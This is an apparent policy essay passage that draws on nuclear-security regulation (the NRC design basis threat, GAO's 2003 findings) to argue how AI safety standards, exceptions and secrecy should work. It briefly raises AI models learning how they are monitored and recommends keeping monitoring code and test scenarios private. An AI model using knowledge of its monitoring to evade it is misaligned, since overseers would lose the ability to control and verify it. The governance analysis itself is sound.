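Setting a standard that is too expensive to meet can reduce security, because companies seek exemptions, delay, or comply only on paper. Suppose a moderate standard would stop 80% of attacks at every site. A stricter one would stop 95%, but half the sites could not meet it, and the regulator would exempt them. If the exempt sites stopped only 50% of attacks, the stricter standard would stop 72.5% averaged across sites, less than the moderate one. Attackers who could choose their target would go to the exempt sites, where half of all attacks would succeed.

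Facility operators also know things that threat analysts do not. The industry was right that a barrier against a larger bomb needs land that some sites did not have. Excluding operators from the discussion would have produced a rule those sites could not follow.

Instead of lowering the threat for everyone, the regulator could keep the larger bomb in the standard and let only the sites without enough land plan for the smaller one, as one commissioner wanted in 2003. In the example above, that would mean 95% protection at half the sites and 80% at the rest. This would match the moderate standard against an attacker who seeks out the weaker sites and do better against other attackers. It would also leave a record of which sites fall short.

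The equivalent for AI would be to keep a demanding adversary in the standard and give developers that can't yet withstand it written, temporary exceptions that limit what their models may do. The drawbacks are greater than in the nuclear case, because the developers with exceptions may have the most capable models. A negotiated standard is therefore easier to defend if a developer that can't meet it must accept less access for its model rather than just promise to improve.

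### Secrecy or publication

The IAEA advises governments to protect a design basis threat as sensitive information. An attacker who knew how many people and which weapons the guards had prepared for could bring more people or different weapons. AI developers have a similar worry about models learning how they are monitored.

Secrecy also protects weak standards from public scrutiny. In 2003 the commissioners removed two weapons against their analysts' advice, and the public learned of it only three years later, from GAO. The same secrecy prevents a regulator that has set a strong standard from proving it. GAO observed that secrecy had made it difficult for the NRC to ease concerns about security at the plants.

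GAO wrote two versions of its report. The public version describes which kinds of recommendation the commissioners changed, who had objected and the reasons they gave, but omits the weapons and the number of attackers. Congress received those details in a classified version. AI developers could similarly publish the adversary's general attributes, the limits on harm and the reasons for each exclusion, while keeping the monitoring code and test scenarios private. Reviewers whom the developer does not choose would need to see both the public and private material. Otherwise, nobody outside the company could tell whether the published description matched the adversary used to test the safeguards.
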